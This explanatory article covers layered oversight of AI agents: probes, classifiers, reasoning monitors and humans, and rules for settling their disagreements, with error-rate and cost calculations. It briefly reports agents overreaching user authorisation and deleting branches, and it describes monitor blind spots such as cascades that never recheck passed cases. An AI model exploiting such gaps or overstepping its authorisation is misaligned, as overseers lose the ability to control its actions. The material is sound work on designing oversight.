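# Settling disagreements between cheap and expensive overseers of AI systems

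## Layered oversight and the two kinds of disagreement

Companies that run AI systems usually have overseers check at least some of what a model writes or is about to do and judge whether to let it through. An overseer can be a small program, another AI model or a person. Overseers differ enormously in price, so most large developers use several at once. A cheap one can check everything, while an expensive one can usually check only part of it. Two overseers will eventually disagree about the same case, so the system's designer has to decide beforehand which verdict stands.

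Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (an AI model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text) to free up disk space. The agent finds a folder of old results and proposes a command to delete it. Before the command runs, a fast filter decides only whether to block it. The filter errs on the side of caution and mass deletion looks dangerous, so it decides to block the command. A slower model then works through the same request step by step, notes that the user did ask for more space, and concludes that the command is fine. If asked, the programmer might remember that the folder holds the only copy of a year's measurements, or might click "approve" without reading.

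Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works much like this in its "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a first stage that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. A second stage reasons at length, but runs only on what the first stage flags. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. The company's internal incident log includes an example of the danger, in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote server.

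Giving every case to the best overseer available costs too much. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the first. Layering can reduce the cost of oversight. Anthropic's first filters against requests for help with weapons added 23.7% to computing costs. The next version, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, uses a very cheap check to screen all traffic and a stronger classifier to read only what that check flags, and it adds about 1%.

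Human attention is scarcer still. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats it as a finite budget that a system draws on each time it escalates a case, meaning it hands the case to another overseer instead of deciding it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent may work freely. An AI reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7, and in 3 of those the agent stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, the agent would have had to interrupt a person for all 720.

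Some expensive overseers check cases without a referral from a cheaper one. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all tool use by its model GPT-6 Astra, for both customers and staff, at a "significant compute cost".

### The overseers, from cheapest to dearest

The cheapest of the usual overseers is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A score above a chosen threshold counts as harmful. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only this small calculation. Kramár and colleagues built more elaborate probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and these performed about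 as well as a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones.

The next overseer is the small classifier, a separate and smaller language model that its developers have trained further to sort harmful text from harmless. It has to process the text from scratch, so it uses more computation than a probe. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives illustrative figures because the true ones are commercial secrets: 0.1% of the guarded model's computation for a simple probe, 0.6% to 9% for small classifiers, and 25% for a large one.

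A prompted reasoning model, which costs even more to run, is a general-purpose model that receives written instructions on what counts as harmful and reasons through the case before answering. OpenAI has used one to guard against biological misuse of its GPT-5 models. *Exstill* (2026) describes a fast classifier that first identifies the topic and a reasoning model that then determines whether the user may see the response.

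Human overseers cost the most per case and take the longest. Some approve actions one at a time, like the programmer with the disk-space problem. Others wait for an alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes a system that monitors internal use and pages staff who can stop the work.

### Verdicts, errors and disagreements

An overseer's two basic verdicts are a flag, which means "this looks harmful", and a pass, which means "this looks fine". If the final verdict is a flag, the system responds with a block, which means it withholds the output or stops the command. Much of the design of layered oversight concerns what happens between a flag and a block. When Anthropic's probe flags a conversation, for instance, the user notices nothing, because the flag only sends the conversation to the stronger classifier.

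Overseers make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful case that an overseer passes, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. Engineers state the miss rate as a share of harmful cases and the false-alarm rate as a share of harmless ones, so equal rates can mean very different numbers of errors. The difference depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their cost calculations that the base rate is negligible in real traffic. If it is one in 10,000 and an overseer wrongly flags one harmless case in a hundred, the overseer will raise about a hundred false alarms for every harmful case.

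With one cheap and one expensive overseer, four combinations of verdicts are possible.

| | Expensive overseer flags | Expensive overseer passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap overseer flags** | Agreement that the case is harmful | Disagreement: a cheap-only flag |
| **Cheap overseer passes** | Disagreement: an expensive-only flag | Agreement that the case is harmless |

Agreement between the overseers doesn't prove they are right, since both can make the same mistake. But only the two cases where they disagree leave something to settle.

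The disk-space case is a cheap-only flag, meaning that the filter flagged the action and the reasoning model did not. Cheap-only flags are common when the cheap overseer is cautious. When Anthropic ran its two stages on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, the fast filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions but the full pipeline blocked only 0.4%, so the reasoning stage overturned about 95% of the filter's false alarms. It also overturned some correct flags. On a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the share that got through rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with the full pipeline. A cheap-only flag may therefore be a false alarm or a real problem that the expensive overseer has missed.

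An expensive-only flag occurs when the expensive overseer would flag something that the cheap one passes. Suppose the agent proposes to run a script with the harmless name "tidy" that contains a line erasing the user's home folder. The filter passes the command because of its name, but a reasoning model that read the script would flag it. This disagreement is discovered only if the expensive overseer looks at cases the cheap one has passed. That never happens in a cascade, a chain in which each overseer receives only what the one before it escalated. A log from Claude Code's two stages can therefore contain thousands of cheap-only flags but no expensive-only ones, and their absence is not evidence of how often the filter misses.

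Some designs hide both kinds of disagreement. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe passes cases with low scores and flags cases with high scores, and the larger model decides only the cases in between. No case is decided by both, so their disagreements are never seen.

### Accuracy, information and authority

The word "expensive" tends to cover three properties that don't always occur together, so the expensive overseer may not be the better judge and should not win every disagreement by default.

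An accurate overseer seldom misses harmful cases or raises false alarms. More expensive AI models are often more accurate. Trębacz and colleagues report that stronger models were better both at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. But when overseers are of different kinds, the more expensive one can be far less accurate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the far cheaper classifier stopped 89%.

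Overseers can also disagree because they often judge the same case on different evidence. Claude Code's two stages are unusual in receiving the same input apart from the final instruction, so their disagreements come from how much each one reasoned and how cautious it was told to be. A probe reads the model's internal state while a text classifier reads the words, and Anthropic found in testing that each detected things the other could not. Human overseers can miss information too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command.

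Giving an overseer more information does not always improve its decisions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the Claude Code classifier, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision, and withholds the results of the agent's tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overreaching actions. OpenAI's Codex reviewer, by contrast, receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and can run read-only checks, according to *Auto-review*. Two reasoning models could thus judge the same proposed deletion using quite different information.

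When missing information causes the disagreement, supplying it may end the dispute, and choosing a winner may be the wrong remedy. Claude Code supplies missing information for one kind of deletion. When a command would discard any unsaved changes to a project, it first checks whether there are any and adds the answer to what the classifier reads.

An overseer has authority when its verdict is binding. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. Designers decide which overseers get this right, and they don't have to give it to the most expensive one. The cheapest check in Claude Code is a deny rule, a fixed pattern that forbids matching commands. The rule involves no judgement, but according to Anthropic's documentation it blocks commands in every mode of operation,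 including the one that skips nearly all other checks. An extension that the user has installed can still let some of these commands through.

A user's approval does not always override an AI overseer. Anthropic's auto mode classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, whatever the user says in conversation. A user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the retry goes back to the AI reviewer, which treats the approval as evidence and can deny the action again.

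### When no verdict arrives

Any rule for settling disagreements depends on the overseers answering, and sometimes one does not. The programmer may be at lunch, or the reviewing model may time out. The command will still either run or not run, so if the designers do not choose a default, the system will have one anyway. Waiting forever has the same effect as blocking the command, and it also halts all the work that depends on the answer.

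Claude Code's auto mode defaults to denial when an overseer doesn't answer. Under the standard settings, if the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, auto mode bypasses the classifier and asks the person at the terminal, who has two minutes to respond. If nobody does, according to Anthropic's documentation, the system denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead, so that an unattended session can continue. After three unanswered questions, it denies such deletions immediately, without asking, until the user sends a new message. It also denies an action if the AI reviewer returns no verdict.

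The default can vary by situation. When a helper agent finishes its task and the classifier is unavailable to review the work, Claude Code still delivers the helper's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The default presumably depends on whether a mistake can be corrected later. Someone can still check a report, but may not be able to recover a deleted folder.

An overseer's failure to answer in time also needs its own entry in the records. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. If an operator logged every timeout as a flag, the records would show disagreements between overseers that never happened.

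### Four families of rule

Once both verdicts are in, developers need a rule for combining them. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026) raises the question of whether a majority, a veto or a confidence-weighted consensus should decide when devices such as a smart phone and a smart bed reach opposite conclusions. Developers of AI safeguards choose among these three rules and a fourth that comes from the cascade.

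A veto rule, also called an either-flag rule, blocks a case if any overseer flags it. Under majority voting, the verdict with more than half the votes stands, so settling every disagreement takes at least three overseers. A confidence-weighted rule gives more weight to the votes of overseers that are more confident or, in a version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also mentions, have better past records. Under an escalation-only rule, the cheap overseer can pass a case or escalate it but cannot block it, so the expensive overseer decides every case it receives.

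## How error rates and costs decide who should win

When there are only two overseers and each can only flag or pass, the four families of rule leave only a few distinct options. A majority vote cannot break a one-to-one tie, and giving one overseer's vote more weight lets that overseer decide. The designer can then use elementary probability to find the best remaining rule, if they know how often each overseer errs, how common harmful actions are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

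### Four possible rules

A rule specifies what the system does with an action in four situations: both overseers flag it, only the cheap one does, only the expensive one does, or neither does. The system can block or allow the action in each situation, so there are sixteen possible rules. Many are absurd, such as one that blocks an action when only one overseer flags it but allows it when both do.

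The premise that an extra flag never turns a block into a pass eliminates the absurd rules. A system that blocks actions neither overseer flags must then block everything, and one that passes actions both overseers flag must pass everything. Every other rule follows the overseers when they agree, so the designer only has to choose whether to block or pass in each of the two kinds of disagreement. That gives four rules: the cheap overseer decides, the expensive overseer decides, either flag blocks, or the system blocks only on both flags.

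*Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviewed methods for combining reports from radars and similar sensors. It showed that the best rule always satisfies the premise if the sensors err independently and each raises the alarm more often when there is something to detect. The number of permitted rules grows quickly, from 6 for two sensors to 168 for four and 7,581 for five, counting "always" and "never".

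To compare the four rules, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The cheap overseer catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 8% of the harmless ones, close to the 8.5% that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's fast filter. The expensive overseer catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%. Both check every action.

| Rule | Cheap-only flag | Expensive-only flag | Harmful actions caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
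|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap overseer decides | Block | Pass | 90 | 792 |
| Expensive overseer decides | Pass | Block | 95 | 99 |
| Either flag blocks | Block | Block | 99.5 | about 883 |
| Both flags needed | Pass | Pass | 85.5 | about 8 |

The last two rows come from multiplying the two overseers' error rates. The either-flag rule lets a harmful action through only if both overseers miss it, which happens for 0.5% of harmful actions (10% of 5%). The both-flag rule stops a harmless action only if both overseers raise a false alarm, which happens for 0.08% of harmless actions (8% of 1%).

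This multiplication assumes that the overseers' errors are independent given the truth. The expensive overseer must be equally likely to miss a harmful action whether or not the cheap one missed it, and equally likely to flag a harmless action whether or not the cheap one flagged it. Real overseers often share errors, and *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) shows how the best rule changes when errors are correlated.

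In this example, the cheap overseer should never decide alone, because the expensive one catches more and raises fewer false alarms. The other three rules trade misses against false alarms. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, proved that two identical detectors together can never catch more than either would alone without also raising more false alarms. Catching more without that increase takes at least three detectors. With two overseers, the designer mostly chooses which error to reduce.

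### From verdicts to the odds of harm

To choose among the rules, we need to know how likely the action is to be harmful in each kind of disagreement. This is easiest to calculate in odds, the number of harmful actions for each harmless one. Before anyone has checked an action, the odds of harm, called the prior odds, are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99.

Each verdict then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that verdict occurs on harmful actions than on harmless ones. The cheap overseer flags 90% of harmful actions and 8% of harmless ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/8, or 11.25. Its pass has a ratio of 10/92, or about 0.11. For the expensive overseer, a flag has a ratio of 95/1, or 95, and a pass has a ratio of 5/99, or about 0.05. If the errors are independent given the truth, the ratios can simply be multiplied:

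odds of harm = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the cheap verdict × likelihood ratio of the expensive verdict

When only the cheap overseer flags an action, this gives odds of harm of 1/99 × 11.25 × 0.0505, or about 0.0057, which is a chance of about 0.6%. Counting actions gives the same answer, because 4.5 harmful actions and about 784 harmless ones would receive this pair of verdicts.

Some real flags are much weaker evidence than either of these. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that look for made-up citations, estimates that if 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of the citations GPT-5.1 flagged would be bad. A flag from that model therefore has a likelihood ratio of about two.

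The costs determine how high the odds must be before blocking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the action costs *p* × *M* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

The left side is the odds of harm, and the right side is 1 divided by the cost ratio, *M* / *F*. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block whenever the odds of harm exceed 1 to 50.

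Blocking an action can be the best decision even when the action is probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

| Verdicts | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Chance of harm | Blocking pays above a cost ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 85.5 | 7.9 | 91.5% | 0.09 |
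| Only the expensive overseer flags | 9.5 | 91.1 | 9.4% | 9.6 |
| Only the cheap overseer flags | 4.5 | 784.1 | 0.6% | 174 |
| Neither flags | 0.5 | 9,016.9 | 0.006% | 18,034 |

The last column shows who should win. If a miss is less than about 9.6 times as bad as a false alarm, a flag from only one overseer doesn't justify a block, so the system should require both. Between 9.6 and 174, a lone flag from the expensive overseer justifies a block but one from the cheap overseer doesn't, so the expensive overseer should decide. Above 174, either flag should be enough to block. At the extremes, the system should block nothing if the ratio is below 0.09 and everything if it is above 18,034.

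Adding up the errors confirms this. At a cost ratio of 50, letting the expensive overseer decide produces five misses, each counted as 50 false alarms, and 99 actual false alarms, for a total of 349. The total is 733 for the both-flag rule and 908 for the either-flag rule. At a cost ratio of 500, the either-flag rule has the lowest total, 1,133, compared with 2,599 for letting the expensive overseer decide.

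### When the cheap overseer should win

The expensive overseer wins the middle range because its verdicts are better evidence, as measured by the odds ratio, which is the likelihood ratio of an overseer's flag divided by that of its pass. The odds ratio is 1,881 for the expensive overseer and about 104 for the cheap one. If exactly one of the two lone flags justifies a block, it is always the one from the overseer with the higher odds ratio, regardless of the price of a check.

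Suppose the expensive overseer is instead a tired person who catches 60% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The person's odds ratio is only 28.5. The cheap overseer should now decide at cost ratios between about 21 and 76, and the person should never decide alone. Such a weak overseer is plausible, since Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The width of the middle range depends on how much the two overseers' odds ratios differ. In the original example, the upper limit is about 18 times the lower one because the expensive overseer's odds ratio is about 18 times the cheap one's. If the odds ratios were equal, the range would vanish, and the designer would only have to choose between blocking when both overseers flag and blocking when either does.

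The cost of a check does matter in another way, because the rules need different numbers of checks. Under the both-flag rule, the expensive overseer needs to check only the 882 actions that the cheap one flags. If it decides every case, it must check all 10,000. Suppose one of its checks costs a hundredth as much as a false alarm. The 9,118 extra checks then cost as much as 91 false alarms, which raises the lower limit from 9.6 to about 19. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) includes the same kind of cost in its analysis of how many reviewers an organisation should have.

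### Radar stations and investment projects

Chair and Varshney (1986) solved the general problem in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*. They considered a centre that receives only a yes or no from each of several detectors, and found that it should weight each verdict by the detector's reliability, add up the weighted verdicts and compare the total with a threshold.

Their rule is the multiplication above, written in base-10 logarithms so that the ratios add. The prior odds in the example contribute −2.0. A flag from the cheap overseer adds 1.05 and a pass subtracts 0.96, while a flag from the expensive overseer adds 1.98 and a pass subtracts 1.30. The total is about −1.0 when only the expensive overseer flags and about −2.2 when only the cheap one does. At a cost ratio of 50 the threshold is −1.7, which lies between these totals, so the expensive overseer wins both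 kinds of disagreement.

The logarithmic form extends easily to any number of overseers. However, *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rule is optimal only for fixed verdicts with independent errors and known error rates. Even then, it is optimal only among methods that use the bare verdicts, and an overseer that reports a graded score can supply more information.

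The same trade-off appears in economics. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. A project goes ahead in a "hierarchy" only if two reviewers in turn approve it, whereas one approval is enough in a "polyarchy". If the project is an agent's action and approval is a pass, a hierarchy is the either-flag rule and a polyarchy is the both-flag rule.

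A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two systems differ only on projects with mixed reviews, so the better system depends on whether those projects are profitable on average. Their basic model doesn't include a rule in which one reviewer decides, because it assumes the reviewers are equally good.

They then drop the assumption, used in the running example, that error rates stay the same whichever rule is in force. A reviewer who knows that one approval is enough has reason to be stricter, and in their model the reviewers in a polyarchy do set a higher bar. The equivalent for AI overseers is to make each one quicker to flag under a both-flag rule. Claude Code's deliberately cautious first filter is an example.

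Adjusting the overseers can change which rule is best. Sah and Stiglitz found that when reviewers' standards are fixed, a higher proportion of good projects favours the polyarchy. But in a worked case where gains and losses were equal and reviewers chose their own standards, the hierarchy did better when most projects were good. A designer should therefore tune the overseers for each rule before comparing the rules. This can be laborious because each overseer's best setting depends on the other's. Viswanathan and Varshney describe finding the best combination as computationally complex even when the overseers' errors are independent.

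### Costs that nobody can price

The cost ratio is the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. It is difficult to value a year's lost measurements, and even more so an injury or a leaked secret. Elkan notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money, but the designer still has to compare the two errors on one scale.

A rough comparison of the two errors is often enough. In the running example, the expensive overseer should decide whenever a miss is between 9.6 and 174 times as bad as a false alarm, so the designer need not choose between 30 and 100. It may help to ask how many needless interruptions the designer would accept to prevent one harmful action. If the answer is more than ten but less than a hundred, the expensive overseer should decide. Any choice of rule implies a range for this ratio, even if the designer never states one. For example,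 a designer who blocks an action when either overseer flags it is treating a miss as at least 174 times as bad as a false alarm.

Another option is to limit false alarms. Thomopoulos and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson method, in which the designer fixes an acceptable false-alarm rate and then catches as much as possible within it. If staff can handle 100 false alarms per 10,000 actions, the expensive overseer should decide. If they can handle only 50, the system should require both overseers to flag an action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends setting the threshold for monitoring AI agents by how many alerts the operations team can handle.

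A limit like this is practical, but it reflects the size of the team, not how serious the harm would be. It would allow the same 50 alerts whether the missed actions misnamed files or deleted backups. It works best as a constraint on a choice that the designer has also checked against the harm from each kind of error.

Costs also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $5,000 payment if the chance is above about 2.3%.

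The same reasoning applies to agents, so a system could use the same two overseers with different rules for different actions. It could stop an agent from renaming a file only if both overseers flag the action, let the expensive overseer decide about installing software, and block the deletion of a backup if either overseer flags it. The overseers' error rates might differ between kinds of action and would need measuring separately for each.

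### Base rates that nobody knows

A designer who has settled on a cost ratio can still choose the wrong rule by misjudging the base rate, which is the share of actions that are harmful. The following limits use the same two overseers and change only the base rate.

| Base rate | Require both flags below a cost ratio of | Block on either flag above a cost ratio of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 16 |
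| 1% | 9.6 | 174 |
| 0.1% | 97 | 1,758 |
| 0.01% | 968 | 17,598 |

The expensive overseer should decide when harm is too rare to block on either flag but too common to require both. At a cost ratio of 50, for example, either flag should block if 10% of actions are harmful, the expensive overseer should decide if 1% are, and the system should require both flags if only 0.1% are. This is because more of the lone flags are false alarms when harm is rarer.

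The best decision rule depends on the base rate and the cost ratio only through their product, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note for classifiers in general. A designer who is unsure of both therefore needs to estimate only the product, which is the total cost of passing every harmful action divided by the total cost of blocking every harmless one. In the running example, the expensive overseer should decide when this product is between about 0.1 and 1.8.

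Tests of overseers often contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does, which can make the overseers' flags look much more trustworthy than they are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect for one detector. On two datasets where most items were positive, an average of 95.5% of its flags were correct. On a third, where only 10.5% of items were positive, 18.3% of its flags were correct. Bayes' rule with the correct base rate predicted 17.7%.

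A low base rate can also undo the apparent advantage of combining overseers. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of images were AI-generated, about 57% of the single detector's flags would be right but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble raised false alarms 9.4 times as often. The ensemble could still be the better choice if missed images did enough harm to justify the extra false alarms.

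For overseers of AI agents, attacks may be rarer still. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector rated an attacked run as more suspicious than a normal one 88% of the time. But if 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one, and if 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

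Elkan proves a formula for correcting the probability of harm when only the base rate changes. In terms of odds, it amounts to multiplying the old odds of harm by the new prior odds and dividing by the old prior odds. If a flag from the expensive overseer alone meant a 9.4% chance of harm at a base rate of 1%, it means about a 1% chance at a base rate of 0.1%.

The base rate is usually uncertain, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting results over a plausible range. If the same rule is best across that range, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common and a flag is therefore more likely to be correct. Codex's sandbox may have a similar effect, since Codex's AI reviewer sees only actions that would leave the sandbox.

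### Error rates that move

Elkan's correction assumes that harmful and harmless actions each still look as they did in the tests. Both assumptions may fail after deployment, as attackers change their methods, users find new tasks, and the developer replaces the agent with a newer model.

Suppose new kinds of attack reduce the expensive overseer's catch rate from 95% to 70% while everything else stays the same. When only the cheap overseer raises a flag, the chance of harm is now 3.3% instead of 0.6%, because a pass from the expensive overseer is weaker evidence of safety. The range of cost ratios in which the expensive overseer should decide shrinks from 9.6–174 to about 13–29. A designer with a cost ratio of 50 should therefore switch to blocking when either overseer raises a flag, but the verdicts may not make that obvious.

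A fall like this can occur even between the data used to set a threshold and the data used to test it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports a detector whose threshold was meant to catch 80% of attacks but caught 68% in testing. False-alarm rates also depend on the traffic. Several of the detectors flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones, so a deployment with many difficult cases would have more false alarms than a test with few. In the running example, if the expensive overseer's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 5%, a flag from that overseer alone would justify a block only if the cost ratio were above about 48.

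When only the cheap overseer flags an action, the number that matters most is the expensive overseer's miss rate. It is also among the hardest to measure, because estimating it takes examples of real harm, which are scarce. Anthropic's set of real overreaching actions by Claude Code, for instance, has only 52. Even if the expensive overseer were tested on 100 harmful actions and missed 5, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate would run from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The cost ratio above which a lone cheap flag should block the action could then be anywhere from about 77 to 530.

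Operators can try to estimate error rates from live traffic. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a way to do this for Chair and Varshney's rule without knowing the right answers. The method scores each detector against the combined verdict of all the others and keeps a running count. With only two overseers, each can be scored only against the other, so a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which. The operator therefore has to determine the right answer independently in some disputed cases. The operator also needs to sample cases that both overseers passed, because shared mistakes never appear as disagreements.

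## Veto: when one flag is enough to block

Under the either-flag rule, a case passes only if every overseer passes it, however many overseers there are. In the running example, this rule caught more harmful actions than any other rule, but it also stopped more harmless ones. A single flag blocks the case regardless of how unsure that overseer is, how often it has been wrong, or how many others disagree.

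Under a veto, the order in which overseers answer doesn't affect the result, and an extra overseer can turn a pass into a block but never a block into a pass. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves both properties in the proof checker Lean for a system of fixed rules that decides which commands an AI agent may run. A safety team can therefore add a check without weakening the old ones, but it may keep adding checks without noticing their combined drawbacks.

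### Vetoes over actions and vetoes over alarms

Designers use "veto" for two opposite powers. An overseer with a veto over the action can block a case on its own, while an overseer with a veto over the alarm can dismiss a flag on its own and let the case through. If every overseer has a veto over the action, any single flag blocks the case, which is the either-flag rule. If every overseer has a veto over the alarm, the system blocks a case only when all of them flag it, which for two overseers is the both-flag rule.

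In Claude Code, a deny rule can veto an action, and the slower reasoning stage can override an alarm from the fast filter.

A policy that gives "every reviewer a veto" could mean that any reviewer can block an action, or that any reviewer can dismiss an alarm. The first kind of veto lets fewer harmful actions through but blocks more harmless ones, and the second does the reverse. Suppose ten overseers err independently, and each catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If any of them can block an action, almost no harmful actions get through, but the system blocks 9.6% of harmless ones. If any of them can dismiss an alarm, false alarms almost disappear, but about 40% of harmful actions get through because at least one overseer misses them.

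From here on, "veto" without further description means a veto over the action.

### How false alarms add up

If *n* overseers each independently flag a share *f* of harmless cases by mistake, the probability that all of them pass a harmless case is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A rule that blocks on any single flag therefore blocks 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of harmless cases. For ten overseers at 1% each, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

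An agent's task usually takes many actions, and one needless block can interrupt the whole task. The last column below is for a task of 50 harmless actions, assuming false alarms are also independent from one action to the next.

| Overseers, each wrongly flagging 1% | Harmless actions blocked | Tasks with at least one needless block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 63% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 92% |
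| 10 | 9.6% | 99% |

Real overseers' false alarms often overlap. Ten overseers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions would together block 1% of those actions if their false alarms overlapped completely, and 10% if they never overlapped. But overseers that share false alarms may well share misses too, in which case adding more of them would catch little that one would miss.

Even when overseers' errors are independent, each added overseer with a veto catches fewer additional harmful actions than the last, but adds almost as many false alarms. Suppose overseers review 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless actions, and each catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The second overseer catches 4.75 more harmful actions and adds 98 false alarms, so it is worth having if a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The third catches about 0.24 more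 and adds 97 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a miss is more than about 409 times as bad, and for the fourth the threshold is around 8,000 times.

Vetoes are more attractive when overseers are too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that AI models judging other models' outputs seldom reject bad ones, so a majority vote among 14 judges caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. A "minority veto", which rejected an output if any four of the 14 did, worked better. After the researchers repaired missing data, its largest error across the six models evaluated was 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for an ensemble that required eight votes. Requiring four flags instead of one limits the damage a single bad judge can do.

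The same approach works with scores. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, the best way to combine AI graders' marks was to take the lowest. AI graders may favour answers from their own model family, but under this rule an inflated mark has no effect if another grader gives a lower one.

### When the least reliable overseer stops the work

Because any single flag blocks an action, the least accurate overseer can cause most of the mistaken blocks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested vetoes on an AI agent that handled airline bookings. Before the agent changed a booking, a series of fixed rules checked the change against the airline's policy and the booking database, and the first failed check blocked it. With four such rules, a small model completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%.

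The researchers then checked the blocks made by five candidate rules, including those four. A rule about cancellations was right in all 161 of its blocks. A rule about baggage was wrong in 40 of its 42, where it stopped changes that the correct solution required. Those 40 were most of the 63 mistaken blocks, though the rule made only 13% of all 320.

An overseer's veto changes the outcome only when no other overseer flags the case, so the designer should judge the veto by those lone flags rather than by the overseer's overall accuracy. If all 42 of the baggage rule's blocks were lone flags, its veto would be worth keeping only if a miss were more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

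A correct block can also leave the work undone. On one airline task, the veto protected the database, but the agent kept getting the same rejection instead of finding a permitted solution, and it failed all five attempts.

If ten overseers each have a 1% false-alarm rate and 1% of actions are harmful, the system would stop about 947 harmless actions for every 100 harmful ones. A user who has checked nine false alarms in a row has some reason to expect the tenth to be false too, and may approve the action without reading it. The user may also switch to a mode with fewer checks, or the operator may remove the check that causes the most complaints, even if it also catches the most harm.

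Extra false alarms can cancel the benefit of a veto if they lead users to run even a small share of actions unchecked. In the running example, the either-flag rule catches 99.5% of harmful actions, while letting the expensive overseer decide catches 95%. If users run more than about 4.5% of actions unchecked, and those actions are as dangerous as the rest, the either-flag rule catches fewer harmful actions than the rule it replaced. Comparing the two rules on recorded actions will not show this effect, because the users in the recording cannot react to the new rule.

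### Two ways to shut down a reactor

Nuclear engineers have long given single overseers the power to stop everything. A reactor's protection system reads sensors for quantities such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, describes the common "one-out-of-two" design, in which two separate channels watch the plant and either can shut it down. When the plant needs to shut down, which engineers call a demand, the system fails only if both channels fail. This is the either-flag rule with a shutdown in place of a block. (Other plants use two-out-of-three voting, a form of majority rule.)

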